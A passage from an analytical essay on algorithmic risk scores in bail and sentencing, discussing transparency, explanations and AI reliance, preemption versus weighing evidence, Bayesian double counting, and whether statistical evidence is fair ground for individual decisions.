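The court could publish the tool's results by race, but Davis and Purves reply that results don't reveal everything about how the tool treats people. They use an example from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, counting their lack of education against them uses one injustice to justify another. A list of the factors the tool uses would reveal that education is one of them.

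The argument shows that somebody needs to examine how the tool works, but not that every judge does. Davis and Purves themselves recommend regular audits in which independent experts examine the code. Their evidence that opacity reduces public trust is indirect. They cite a finding that 61 percent of Black people and 49 percent of white people thought risk assessments unfair to people up for parole, but people may think so for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

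An audit does less for an individual defendant. Davis and Purves mention a New York prisoner who was denied parole after an assessment that contained a significant error. Because the formula was secret, he couldn't prove that the error had affected the result. The chance to dispute wrong answers, which satisfied the *Loomis* court, was therefore not enough for him. With the PSA, he could have proved it. If staff in Tuolumne County recorded the man in the worked example as 21 when he was 23, his lawyer could redo the sum and show that he belongs at Level 2, not Level 3.

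The judge also owes the defendant reasons. The principle of public reason, which Davis and Purves discuss, requires officials who use force against people to justify it by standards that any reasonable person could accept. A judge who can say only that a secret formula rated the defendant high risk has given him no reasoning he can dispute.

### Accuracy before transparency

Morin‑Martel argues that when accuracy and transparency conflict in bail decisions, choosing accuracy does more to make judges seem trustworthy. The software he has in mind would alert a judge only when she was about to release someone with a very high risk score or detain someone with a very low one, and she could still go ahead. He points out that judges already rely on DNA analysis and on experts whose reasoning they don't fully understand. He concedes that lawyers can cross-examine an expert, so he proposes frequent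 audits of the software as a different safeguard. However, the audits would have no data on what people detained because of an alert would have done if released.

Morin‑Martel's main evidence is a 2018 survey in which 63.4 percent of respondents preferred a more accurate algorithm that was not transparent to a transparent one that was less accurate. He applies this only to perceived trustworthiness and allows that people may want transparency for other reasons. One is that defendants need to be able to contest the case against them, and a majority's willingness to give up that ability doesn't settle whether a court may take it away.

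The conflict may also be less common than the argument suggests. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin maintains that no high-stakes public decision needs a model too complex for people to interpret, although in New York the complex algorithm predicted significantly better than a logistic regression. The argument also gives little support to trade secrecy, because publishing a formula makes it less accurate only if defendants learn to tailor their answers to it. Morin‑Martel himself sees strong ethical reasons against using tools like COMPAS for public decisions.

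### Do explanations improve reliance?

If a complex system's advice came with an explanation, a judge might not have to choose between accuracy and transparency. A useful explanation would help her accept good advice and reject bad advice. In several recent experiments, however, explanations mainly made people agree with algorithmic advice more often.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants received an AI's advice with a plain-language explanation and others the advice alone. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance overall, but if the advice was usually right, anything that made people more likely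 to agree with it would do the same.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) is closer to a judge's situation, because in part of the experiment participants knew something relevant that the AI did not. The experimenters told them explicitly which fact the AI lacked. The figures show how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI:

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
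|---|---|---|---|
| Participant has no extra knowledge | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Participant has extra knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

People agreed with the AI less often when they had information the AI lacked. But seeing its reasoning made them agree more, even though that reasoning could not have accounted for the missing fact. A judge who has just heard a witness describe a threat may be in the same position.

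In a conceptual paper, Lack and colleagues discuss why this might happen. They focus on chains of thought, the text a language model generates before its answer. Generating this text can make the answer more accurate, but the text doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary. Lack and colleagues argue that the text makes the system seem to reason as a person would, and that people defer to the system when they also believe it knows better than they do. They cite a study in which some participants, after seeing an explanation that contradicted medical facts, concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

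Expertise may partly protect people from relying too much on AI advice. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, which Lack and colleagues also cite, explanations led laypeople to defer more to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Judges are experts in law but not in prediction, so it is unclear which group they resemble.

Explanations that people can check have had better results, so Lack and colleagues may go too far in discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants could follow a citation from a chatbot's claim to the analysis behind it. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less so. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched a model's claims to evidence in scholarly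 papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the display, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. Such a small study could have missed a modest effect. A judge would probably find a reference to a page in the case file more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

### What testing cannot replace

Testing can establish whether people with high scores are rearrested more often. A judge who has a sound local study learns little more about this from reading the formula, and publishing the formula doesn't answer the question if nobody has tested it locally.

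To contest a score, a defendant needs information about how it was produced in his own case. Pozzi describes Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works in general, how its code carries this out, and how the program ran on one occasion. A defendant who claims that an answer in his assessment is wrong mainly needs the last of these. A court could order the company to rerun the assessment with the correct answer. This would have shown the New York prisoner whether the error mattered, without revealing the formula. A defendant who objects to the factors themselves, or to their weights, needs to see those as well.

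To notice reasons not to rely on a score, a judge needs to know what the tool counts, what it leaves out, and where and on whom researchers tested it. She doesn't need to know how much weight the tool gives each factor. If doctors had known that NarxCare counted pets' prescriptions, they could have questioned Kathryn's score without understanding the rest of the program.

A judge has to do more when she must give reasons for her decision. With the PSA, she can name the pending charge and the missed court date, and the defendant can respond to both. With COMPAS, she can cite the score and what a study found about people with similar scores, but she can't say how much each of his answers contributed. A language model can give reasons, but she can't be sure that those reasons produced its advice. She can still treat them as suggestions, check each one against the file, and adopt as her own those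 the file supports. The defendant can then dispute her reasons without knowing how the model works.

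## Should a score replace the decision-maker's own judgment or be weighed with it?

Suppose a judge has a sound local study of her county's risk tool and knows which factors the tool counts. After reading a man's file, she would release him, but the tool rates him high risk. She could replace her own judgment with the rating or weigh the rating with the other facts. Philosophers disagree about the same choice when a layperson hears from an expert. Some defend preemption, the view that the expert's verdict should replace the layperson's own reasons. Others defend a total evidence view, on which the layperson should weigh the verdict with all her other reasons.

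### The track-record argument

Preemption comes from Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority. Raz argued that when two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, her decision replaces the reasons they had for settling it one way or the other. If they kept acting on those reasons, there would have been no point in asking her. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). As Christoph Jäger describes her view in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), a person who learns that an authority believes something should believe it too, and the fact that the authority believes it replaces all the person's own earlier reasons bearing on the matter. She doesn't forget those reasons, but they no longer count toward her belief.

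The main argument for preemption, or letting the score replace the judge's own judgment, concerns track records. Suppose the tool is right more often than the judge, but she makes up her own mind first and then gives the tool's answer extra weight whenever the two disagree. She does as well as the tool in the cases where the extra weight changes her mind, but she is still wrong more often than the tool in the disagreements where she keeps her own view. She is therefore less accurate overall than if she had followed the tool every time.

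Some arithmetic shows what this argument assumes. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which both kinds of error are equally bad, and suppose the judge overrides the tool in 30 of them. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right. If she is right in *h* of the 30 overrides, the tool would have been right in the other 30 − *h*, so her overrides change the number of correct decisions by

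*h* − (30 − *h*) = 2*h* − 30.

A judge who overrides the tool in 30 cases improves on it only if she is right in more than 15 of them. If the tool alone would get 70 cases right, she ends up with 64 correct decisions if she is right in 12 of her overrides, and 80 if she is right in 20.

Her accuracy without the tool doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose she would get only 60 of the 100 cases right alone. She and the tool disagree in 40 cases, and she is right in 15 of those. If she insisted on her own view in all 40, she would be back at 60. If she instead overrode the tool only in ten cases where she knew something important that it didn't take into account, and was right in eight of them, the total would be 76, compared with 60 for her alone and 70 for the tool alone.

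A person who is less accurate than the tool overall can still improve on it if she can identify enough of its mistakes. Raz set this possibility aside by assuming that no other relevant information is available. Defenders of preemption can reply that anyone who reliably spots an authority's mistakes must be the better authority on those cases. That reply is good when a layperson disagrees with an astronomer, who almost certainly knows everything the layperson does, but it is less convincing for a judge, who regularly learns things that a formula with nine inputs doesn't include.

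The figure of 15 also depends on the two kinds of error being equally bad. If a needless detention is twice as bad as a rearrest that the court could have prevented, a correct override that releases someone does twice as much good as a mistaken one does harm. A judge whose 30 overrides all release people the tool would have detained then needs to be right in only 11 of them to do better than the tool.

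### Objections to preemption

In a well-known objection to preemption, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's word has replaced everything he believes about how many pills to take, he seems to have no grounds for refusing. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he is more certain that 4,000 pills are too many than that she is a good guide to his health. This is sensible, but it means the patient uses his own reasons about the advice to decide whether the advice should replace them. Preemption then looks like a less complete surrender of judgment than Zagzebski's statement of it suggests.

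Jäger thinks the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons is weakest when the two already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Suppose a judge believes that a defendant will probably miss court, based on his three most recent absences, and the tool also predicts that he will. If the tool's verdict replaces her reason, her belief may be no more accurate than before, and she understands less about why it is true. She also owes the defendant reasons. She could still cite the missed dates in court, but if her belief no longer rested on them, they would not be her actual reasons.

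In *Epistemic Authority: Preemptive Reasons or Proper Basing?* (2018), Katherine Dormandy disputes the strongest argument for preemption, which is its accuracy. She argues that basing a belief on both an authority's view and one's own reasons can be as good a way to reach the truth as preempting, and in some ways better. The judge with ten well-chosen overrides is an example. Jennifer Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), rejects any general policy of adding one's own reasons to an authority's or of replacing one's own with the authority's, even a policy limited to cases where the two agree or cases where they disagree.

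The total evidence view gives little guidance about how much weight the authority's verdict should have. A judge who halves her estimate of a man's risk because he was polite in court can say that she weighed all her evidence, and so can a judge who lowers it by 1 percent. To be useful in a courtroom, the view needs a rule for combining a score with what the judge already knows.

### Lange's rule for AI

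Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes such a rule for what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems that are substantially better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. He thinks the objections to preemption are even stronger for these systems than for human experts. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows few signs of being wrong, such as hesitation or a visible slip in its reasoning. And a doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons without getting any from the system.

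Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, on which an AI's output is a "contributory reason" that the user combines with her own. He states it as a rule with four conditions. The user should withhold or revisit deference if any of them holds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
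- **Conflicting authority:** a human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of them holds, the user defers.

That last step is hard to reconcile with the idea of a contributory reason. Two judges might read the same record that the tool used, and one might think the man is a very low risk while the other thinks he is a moderate one. If the tool rates him high and none of the four conditions holds, both judges defer under Lange's rule and end up with the same belief. If their own reasons had contributed anything, their final beliefs would differ at least slightly. In these cases the rule has the same effect as preemption.

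"Conditional deference" is a more accurate name for the rule. The user's own reasons help decide whether she should defer, but she weighs them against the system's output only when a condition holds. For example, Lange lets her respond to novel evidence by either asking the system for a new assessment or weighing her reasoning against its conclusion. Zagzebski, who allows a patient to stop treating a doctor as an authority, could accept much of this.

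Conditional deference may still be the right policy, and it gives sensible results in some court cases. For example, nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin at the time of *Loomis*, so a judge there should not have deferred to it. Lange himself thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when a condition applies.

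The condition about novel evidence is too easy to satisfy, though. The PSA counts nine factors, and almost any judge knows something about the defendant that isn't among them, so a judge who applied the condition literally would hardly ever defer to the score. The rule needs some test of how important the new evidence is.

Lange also expects his rule to keep experts in practice, since they have to watch for the four conditions, but it would do so only partly. A judge who defers by default gets practice at looking for exceptions but little at estimating risk from an ordinary file, a skill she would need if the county withdrew the tool.

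### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of an important new fact that a formula leaves out in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that generally favored formulas over expert judgment. Suppose a very reliable formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they were too rare to matter in the data behind it, but anyone who knows about this one should predict that he will stay home.

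A defendant might have a high risk score for new violence because of his age and record, but have been paralyzed by a stroke since his last arrest. A judge who ignored the stroke because the tool is usually right would be making an obvious mistake, since the stroke is easy to verify and its effect on his risk is nearly certain. A judge's impression that a defendant is sorry may also be a sign of lower risk, but she can't check it, and she rarely finds out whether the people who seemed sorry were arrested again.

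In the override arithmetic, a true broken leg is a case where the judge is right far more than half the time. But she risks mistaking other facts for broken legs. If she treats 30 facts as decisive and only 12 of them are, she will do worse than the tool.

Broken-leg cases also suggest how to combine a score with other evidence. The philosopher Adam Elga proposes that when you have information that an expert lacks, you should believe what the expert would believe if she had it too. The judge would start from the tool's estimate and adjust it for the stroke, but not for the man's age or record, which the estimate already includes. Unlike preemption, this approach still counts some of the judge's own reasons, and unlike adding all her reasons to the score, it avoids counting twice the ones the tool has used.

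### Counting the same fact twice

An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a certain county, police rearrest 30 percent of the people whom judges release. A tool rates 60 percent of those people "high", so its sensitivity is 0.6. It correctly withholds the rating from 70 percent of everyone else, so its specificity is 0.7, and the remaining 30 percent get a high rating although they are not arrested again. A high rating is therefore twice as common among people who are rearrested, at 60 percent against 30. This factor of two is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule states that

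new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Before the judge sees the rating, the odds that the man will be rearrested are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. A high rating doubles them to 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6/13, or 46 percent.

She then notices that he has a long criminal record, which is also twice as common among people who are rearrested:

| What the judge counts | Odds of rearrest | Probability |
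|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| High rating | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| High rating, then the record as new evidence | 12 to 7 | 63% |

If the tool ignored criminal records and its ratings were otherwise unrelated to them, 63 percent would be correct. But if the tool already used the record, the high rating partly reflects it, and 46 percent remains correct.

Counting the record twice changes the judge's decision only if the threshold for detention lies between her two possible estimates, which are 46 percent if she counts it once and 63 percent if she counts it twice. As with the earlier cutoffs, the threshold is the harm of a false positive (a needless detention) divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative (a mistaken release). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, so she releases the man if she counts the record once and detains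 him if she counts it twice, even though she has the same information in both cases. If a needless detention is twice as bad as a mistaken release, the threshold is 67 percent and she releases him either way.

The figure of 46 percent also rests on the assumption that the rating captures everything the record reveals about risk. A band labeled "high" covers a range of scores, and people with the longest records are probably near the top of it, so a long record may still be a sign of somewhat higher risk among people with the same label. In this example, if the record had a likelihood ratio of just over 7/6 (about 1.17) within that group, the man's risk would exceed 50 percent. The judge should therefore ask for the score behind the label, and ideally for the rearrest rate at that exact score, before she adds anything for the record.

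### Too many overrides, or the wrong ones

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition doesn't distinguish between misjudging how often the AI is right overall and being unable to tell in which cases it is right. The definition also relies on hindsight, so it counts someone who sensibly follows good advice as over-reliant whenever the advice turns out to be wrong.

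In their framework, a person forms her own recommendation, sees the AI's, and chooses between them. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. Guo and colleagues compare her results with three standards:

- The **rational baseline** is the score she would get by always following whichever source is better overall.
- The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the details of each case, and always chooses the one with the better expected result.
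- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.

Reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the distance from the baseline to the rational benchmark, which is the most that combining the two sources could add.

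The earlier example can illustrate this. The tool gets 70 of 100 cases right, which is the baseline. A judge disagrees with it in 40 cases and is right in 15 of them. If the details of each case were enough for an ideal decision-maker to identify all 15, the benchmark would be 85. Here are two judges who hold the same private opinions but override the tool differently:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
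| Overrides, out of 40 disagreements | 30 | 15 |
| Correct overrides | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 64 | 67 |
| Best possible with that many overrides | 70 | 85 |
| Reliance loss | 15 cases | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 cases | 18 cases |

Both judges are right in 40 percent of their overrides, and both do worse than the tool. Judge A would gain most from overriding less often. Judge B already overrides as often as the ideal decision-maker would, so she needs help recognizing which cases are exceptions rather than advice to change how often she overrides.

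Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their opinions.

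In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the tool's prediction from the start, while others predicted on their own first and then revised their answer after seeing it. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. A judge who writes down her own estimate before looking at the score may therefore follow the tool about as often as she should, without getting any better at telling when it is wrong.

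When every case is different, the main calculation can exaggerate the losses because it assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the actual outcome, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Their framework also assumes people choose one recommendation or the other, so it does not describe a judge who lets a score move her estimate from 30 to 40 percent.

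### How radiologists combine evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how far professionals move their estimates after seeing an AI's. In the experiment, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays from past patients and gave the probability of various conditions. Sometimes they were also shown the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI had been trained only on X-rays and was not given the history, so the radiologists sometimes had information that it lacked, as judges do when they use a risk score.

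Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By that measure the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with theirs would have been more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates about 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdicts. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their estimates on average, even though the radiologists adjusted them toward what the AI predicted. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

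More information should not make people's decisions worse on average if they combine it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the parts of the experiment in which the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source in their final odds, where correct updating gives each source a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26.

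The radiologists also made the mistake of the judge who counts the criminal record twice, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both were based on the same X-ray. Double counting often makes an adjustment too large, and giving the AI too little weight can offset this by shrinking the adjustment. But ignoring the overlap can also send an adjustment in the wrong direction, as it did in 22.5 percent of the assessments, and shrinking the adjustment doesn't correct its direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of a condition at 50 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. If only 10 percent of patients have the condition, the AI's 30 percent looks like further evidence for it, and she raises her estimate. But the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow, and 30 percent may be low for a patient with such a shadow,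 in which case she should have lowered her estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given how the radiologists behaved. The best arrangement usually gave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. For one common finding, if missing the condition were serious enough, radiologists would take part in about half the cases, mostly without the AI's help. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction.

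This seriously challenges the usual practice of giving judges a score and asking them to consider it with everything else. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of the AI's output and information about its accuracy before they began, which is probably more preparation than most judges get. Still, courts can't simply copy the arrangement, because letting a tool decide some cases alone would make it determinative in those cases, and no panel of specialists can establish whether a sentence was right. A court could more easily adopt a milder version and show judges only the most informative scores, much as Morin‑Martel's proposed software would alert them only to very high or very low risks. The radiologists' results give this some support, but it may not work the same way with judges.

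### More accurate tools

The more accurate a tool is, the less often a decision-maker can override it and still improve on it. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct the tool's mistakes. If the tool is right in 85 of 100 cases, a decision-maker who overrides it 30 times cannot improve on it, because even if she corrects all 15 mistakes, she also reverses 15 correct answers. If the tool is right in 95, she must override it fewer than ten times to have any chance of improving on it.

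A new fact also has to be stronger to change the decision when the tool is better. With the base rate still at 30 percent and the threshold at 50 percent, the judge might learn a fact that the tool did not use and that is four times as common among people who are not rearrested as among those who are. If the tool's rating has a likelihood ratio of 4, it puts the risk at 63 percent, and the new fact lowers this to 30 percent, so she should release the man. If a much better tool gives a rating with a likelihood ratio of 20, the new fact lowers the risk only from 90 percent to 68 percent, which is too high to justify release.

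Preemption is therefore a good approximation when a tool is very accurate and uses all the relevant evidence the judge has. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because even an excellent tool can't account for a fact nobody has entered, such as a broken leg. Tools with an AUC of around 0.70 and only a few inputs meet neither condition.

A judge is also seldom certain that the tool's estimate is better than hers. Suppose she would estimate a man's risk at 30 percent, and the tool's estimate from the same evidence is 46 percent. If she is 80 percent sure that she should use the tool's figure, and would otherwise use her own, she should settle on about 43 percent. A good local study would make her more confident in the tool and move her estimate closer to 46 percent.

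### What the judge must know about the inputs

To avoid double counting, the judge needs to know which facts went into the score. With the PSA, she can easily see that the pending charge and the missed court date are already included, so neither is a further reason to think the man risky. She may consider his employment separately because the score doesn't include it.

A score may already partly reflect a fact that the tool leaves out. Young people with several convictions are probably more likely than others to be out of work, so a score based on age and convictions already reflects some of the risk that goes with unemployment. The judge needs to know how much difference a job makes among people with the same score. Researchers can find out by comparing the rearrest rates of employed and unemployed people at each score, but she can't work it out from the list of inputs. If no one has done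 such a study, she should give employment less weight than she would without the score.

A judge using COMPAS is in a worse position, because the formula is secret. If the report mentions that a man has no job, she can't tell whether the score already includes that. Loomis's judge cited both Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment, although failures on supervision can already raise the score for violence. If the judge gave each of them full weight as a sign of future crime, he probably counted some of the same facts twice. Requiring other factors to independently support the sentence does not prevent this, because a man's record can support a sentence without the score and still count toward the score.

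The company could solve much of this problem by publishing a list of the inputs to each scale, without their weights. A list would not help much with a language model that was given the whole case file, because nobody can say how much any part of the file affected the advice. The judge can be sure that a fact is new to the model only if it came from outside the file, for example from a witness at the hearing.

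## Is an accurate score a fair ground for a decision about one person?

Suppose a judge has a sound local study of a risk tool, knows what the tool counts, and has not counted any factor twice. She concludes that police rearrest about half of the people with the defendant's score. The defendant can still object that this figure describes what other people did, while his sentence should depend on him. Loomis made this objection when he argued that his sentence was not individualized.

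Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, quotes the philosopher Antony Duff, who argues that even if we think a member of a high-risk group is very likely to turn to crime, respect for his autonomy requires us to presume him harmless until his own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen notes that this presumption ends with a conviction, so it can't explain what is wrong with using a score at sentencing.

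Every prediction about a person relies on traits he shares with others, so a score isn't unfair simply because it compares the defendant with other people. A probation officer who expects a man to miss court because he has missed it three times is relying on how people with such records behave. A formula can even be more individualized than traditional sentencing, since it can take account of dozens of facts about the defendant instead of a few broad categories. But statistics about a group might still be the wrong kind of evidence for punishing one of its members, and it might be unfair to punish him for a pattern in other people's conduct.

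### The prisoners in the yard

In a standard example, ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Security footage shows the other one standing against the wall, but nobody can tell who he is. If prosecutors charge one prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99 percent. Almost everyone agrees that a court should not convict him. Yet a court might well convict him on the word of witnesses, even though they may be wrong more than one time in a hundred. Philosophers call the 99 percent figure bare statistical evidence, and they disagree about what it lacks.

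In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) propose that statistical evidence lacks sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive when we would probably not have it if the claim were false. If the prisoner had stayed by the wall, an honest witness would probably not have reported seeing him attack the guard. But the statistics would have been the same, so a court that relied on them would still have convicted him.

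Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that sensitivity doesn't correctly separate the evidence a court may rely on from the evidence it may not. A witness with a secret grudge might have accused the prisoner whatever he did. Her testimony would be insensitive, but a court that had no reason to doubt her could still properly rely on it. Statistical evidence, by contrast, can be sensitive. Suppose people carry a hundred televisions out of a store during a riot, having paid for only one, and Joe takes his only because he sees others looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he wouldn't have been carrying a television, so the evidence against him would have been different. It would still be wrong to convict him just because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen.

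Smith proposes instead that a conviction needs normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would require more explanation than its being true. If a witness wrongly says that she saw the prisoner attack, there must be some explanation for her error, such as a lie or poor light. But no explanation is needed if he turns out to be the man by the wall, because one of the prisoners had to be that man.

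DNA evidence is a problem for this proposal. Sometimes police find a suspect only by searching a database for a match to DNA from a crime scene, and have little other evidence. An innocent person could match by pure chance, which would need no further explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction based on the match alone. A sensitivity standard would allow it, because if the guilty man had not committed the crime, his DNA would not have been there to find. Smith leaves open whether this is a reason to reject his standard or to reject such convictions.

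Enoch and colleagues doubt that courts should care about either property for its own sake. If they were choosing a legal system for their children, they would prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people to one that convicts only on evidence of the philosophically better kind. They distrust bare statistics for a practical reason. Suppose 98 percent of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and courts convict on that figure alone. John then has no legal incentive to buy a ticket, because a court would convict him whether or not he paid.

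Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes find a defendant liable on statistics alone, because people injured by one of several companies may otherwise get nothing when they can't show which one was responsible. His examples are civil cases about drugs and industrial negligence. They give limited support to longer sentences for high-risk offenders, because in his cases the harm has already happened.

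### Predicting conduct and proving it

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, apply Smith's idea to sentencing. They say that if a man with a high COMPAS score never reoffends, that needs no explanation. But suppose a mother who is close to her son testifies that he has been taking harder drugs, becoming less reliable and getting into more trouble with the law. If he then suddenly stopped committing crimes, they argue, we would look for an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship. They conclude that a severe sentence based on a forecast needs individual evidence of this kind.

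The contrast is less sharp than Schmidt and colleagues suggest, because the mother's forecast also depends on how people in decline usually behave, and some of them recover without any dramatic cause. They accept that individual evidence may be unreliable. If the mother's forecasts were less accurate than the tool's, a court that preferred hers would be making a choice that Enoch and colleagues would reject for their own children.

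Predicting conduct also differs from proving a past act, because a past crime can leave traces, such as fingerprints or memories, while evidence about a future crime can only concern what might lead to it. Sentencing sometimes involves both. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court had to estimate how much heroin a man had smuggled on eight trips, although officers had weighed only what he carried on the last. Prosecutors offered figures for other smugglers at the same airport. An appeals court rejected them because they described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. He had carried a definite amount on each trip, and prosecutors used the figures in place of evidence of that amount.

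A forecast is different because the judge is asking how likely a man is to reoffend, and the rearrest rate among similar people bears directly on that. Smith argues that we may be justified in believing that Joe very likely stole the television, but not in believing that he stole it. Similarly, a judge may say that a man belongs to a group in which police rearrest about half, but she isn't justified in concluding from the score that he will commit another crime.

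A 50 percent risk may still not be a good enough reason to keep him in prison longer. In the yard example, a 99 percent probability was not enough to punish anyone. The man awaiting sentence has at least committed a crime, which gives the state a reason to punish him, but that alone doesn't entitle it to add years because of what similar people did.

### Can people foresee and avoid a high score?

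Jorgensen thinks the right to be treated as an individual is really a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. If some members of a group commit crimes, that doesn't weaken other members' claim against extra burdens, and a lower crime rate for everyone else doesn't compensate a particular man for losing his liberty. She sets three conditions for using a factor to predict crime:

- People must have a real chance to avoid the factor through their own choices.
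- They must be able to find out that it counts and roughly how, so that they can act on this knowledge or object.
- If it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens.

Prior convictions come closest to satisfying these conditions. A person can normally avoid a conviction by obeying the law, and most people know that a record will count against them. Enoch and colleagues add that counting convictions gives people without a record a further reason not to acquire one. But someone who already has a record can't remove it, so if a tool counts old convictions forever, changing his behavior does little to improve his score. The PSA partly avoids this problem for missed court dates, which stop counting toward the score for a new arrest after two years. Jorgensen rejects previous police contact as a factor because she regards it as a mark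 of disadvantage, for which people should not be penalized again.

Age fails the first condition. The man in the PSA example got stricter conditions because he was 21 rather than 23, and he couldn't change his age. The complaint against using age is weaker than the complaint against using race, because everyone is young once. But it still has some force, because only people whom police arrest while they are young bear the burden.

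Jorgensen excludes the number of a person's acquaintances who have arrest records, which may reflect where he lives more than what he has chosen. She is more favorable to counting membership in a violent organization, because people can choose not to join and membership is closely connected with violence. Some friendships are also chosen, but she cites Barbara Underwood's warning that the state should not penalize private choices it has no business influencing.

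Jorgensen also excludes sex, education, income and neighborhood. But leaving out sex can be unfair too, because the tool will then misjudge women's risk, as the *Loomis* court recognized, and women can't avoid that burden either.

A secret formula fails the second condition even if all its inputs are fair. Companies and agencies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their scores. Jorgensen answers that this is a problem only if people can easily change a factor without changing the behavior it is supposed to indicate. For example, a man who attends every hearing to keep his score low is doing what the court wants.

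Her conditions would make predictions less accurate. She points out that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions does at least as well as COMPAS, and her conditions would remove one of those two factors. She accepts that a tool restricted to permissible factors might predict too poorly to be worth using. But abandoning the tool wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge who gives a man a longer sentence on the ground that young men are dangerous treats him just as unfairly.

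### Do risk tools distort sentencing?

A tool with fair inputs might still change how judges understand their work. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that risk tools bring contested assumptions about law into sentencing, an effect she calls domain distortion. One is legal formalism, the view that each case has a single correct answer that a judge can derive from legal rules. Legal realists reply that judging also depends on things outside the legal texts. Pruss cites an experiment in which American federal judges decided invented cases. Whether the defendant had appealing personal characteristics predicted their decisions better than the precedents did, although the judges mentioned only legal principles in their written reasons. Pruss adds that even critics who deplore such bias can accept that law needs interpretation, which a tool can't provide if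 it always gives the same output for the same answers.

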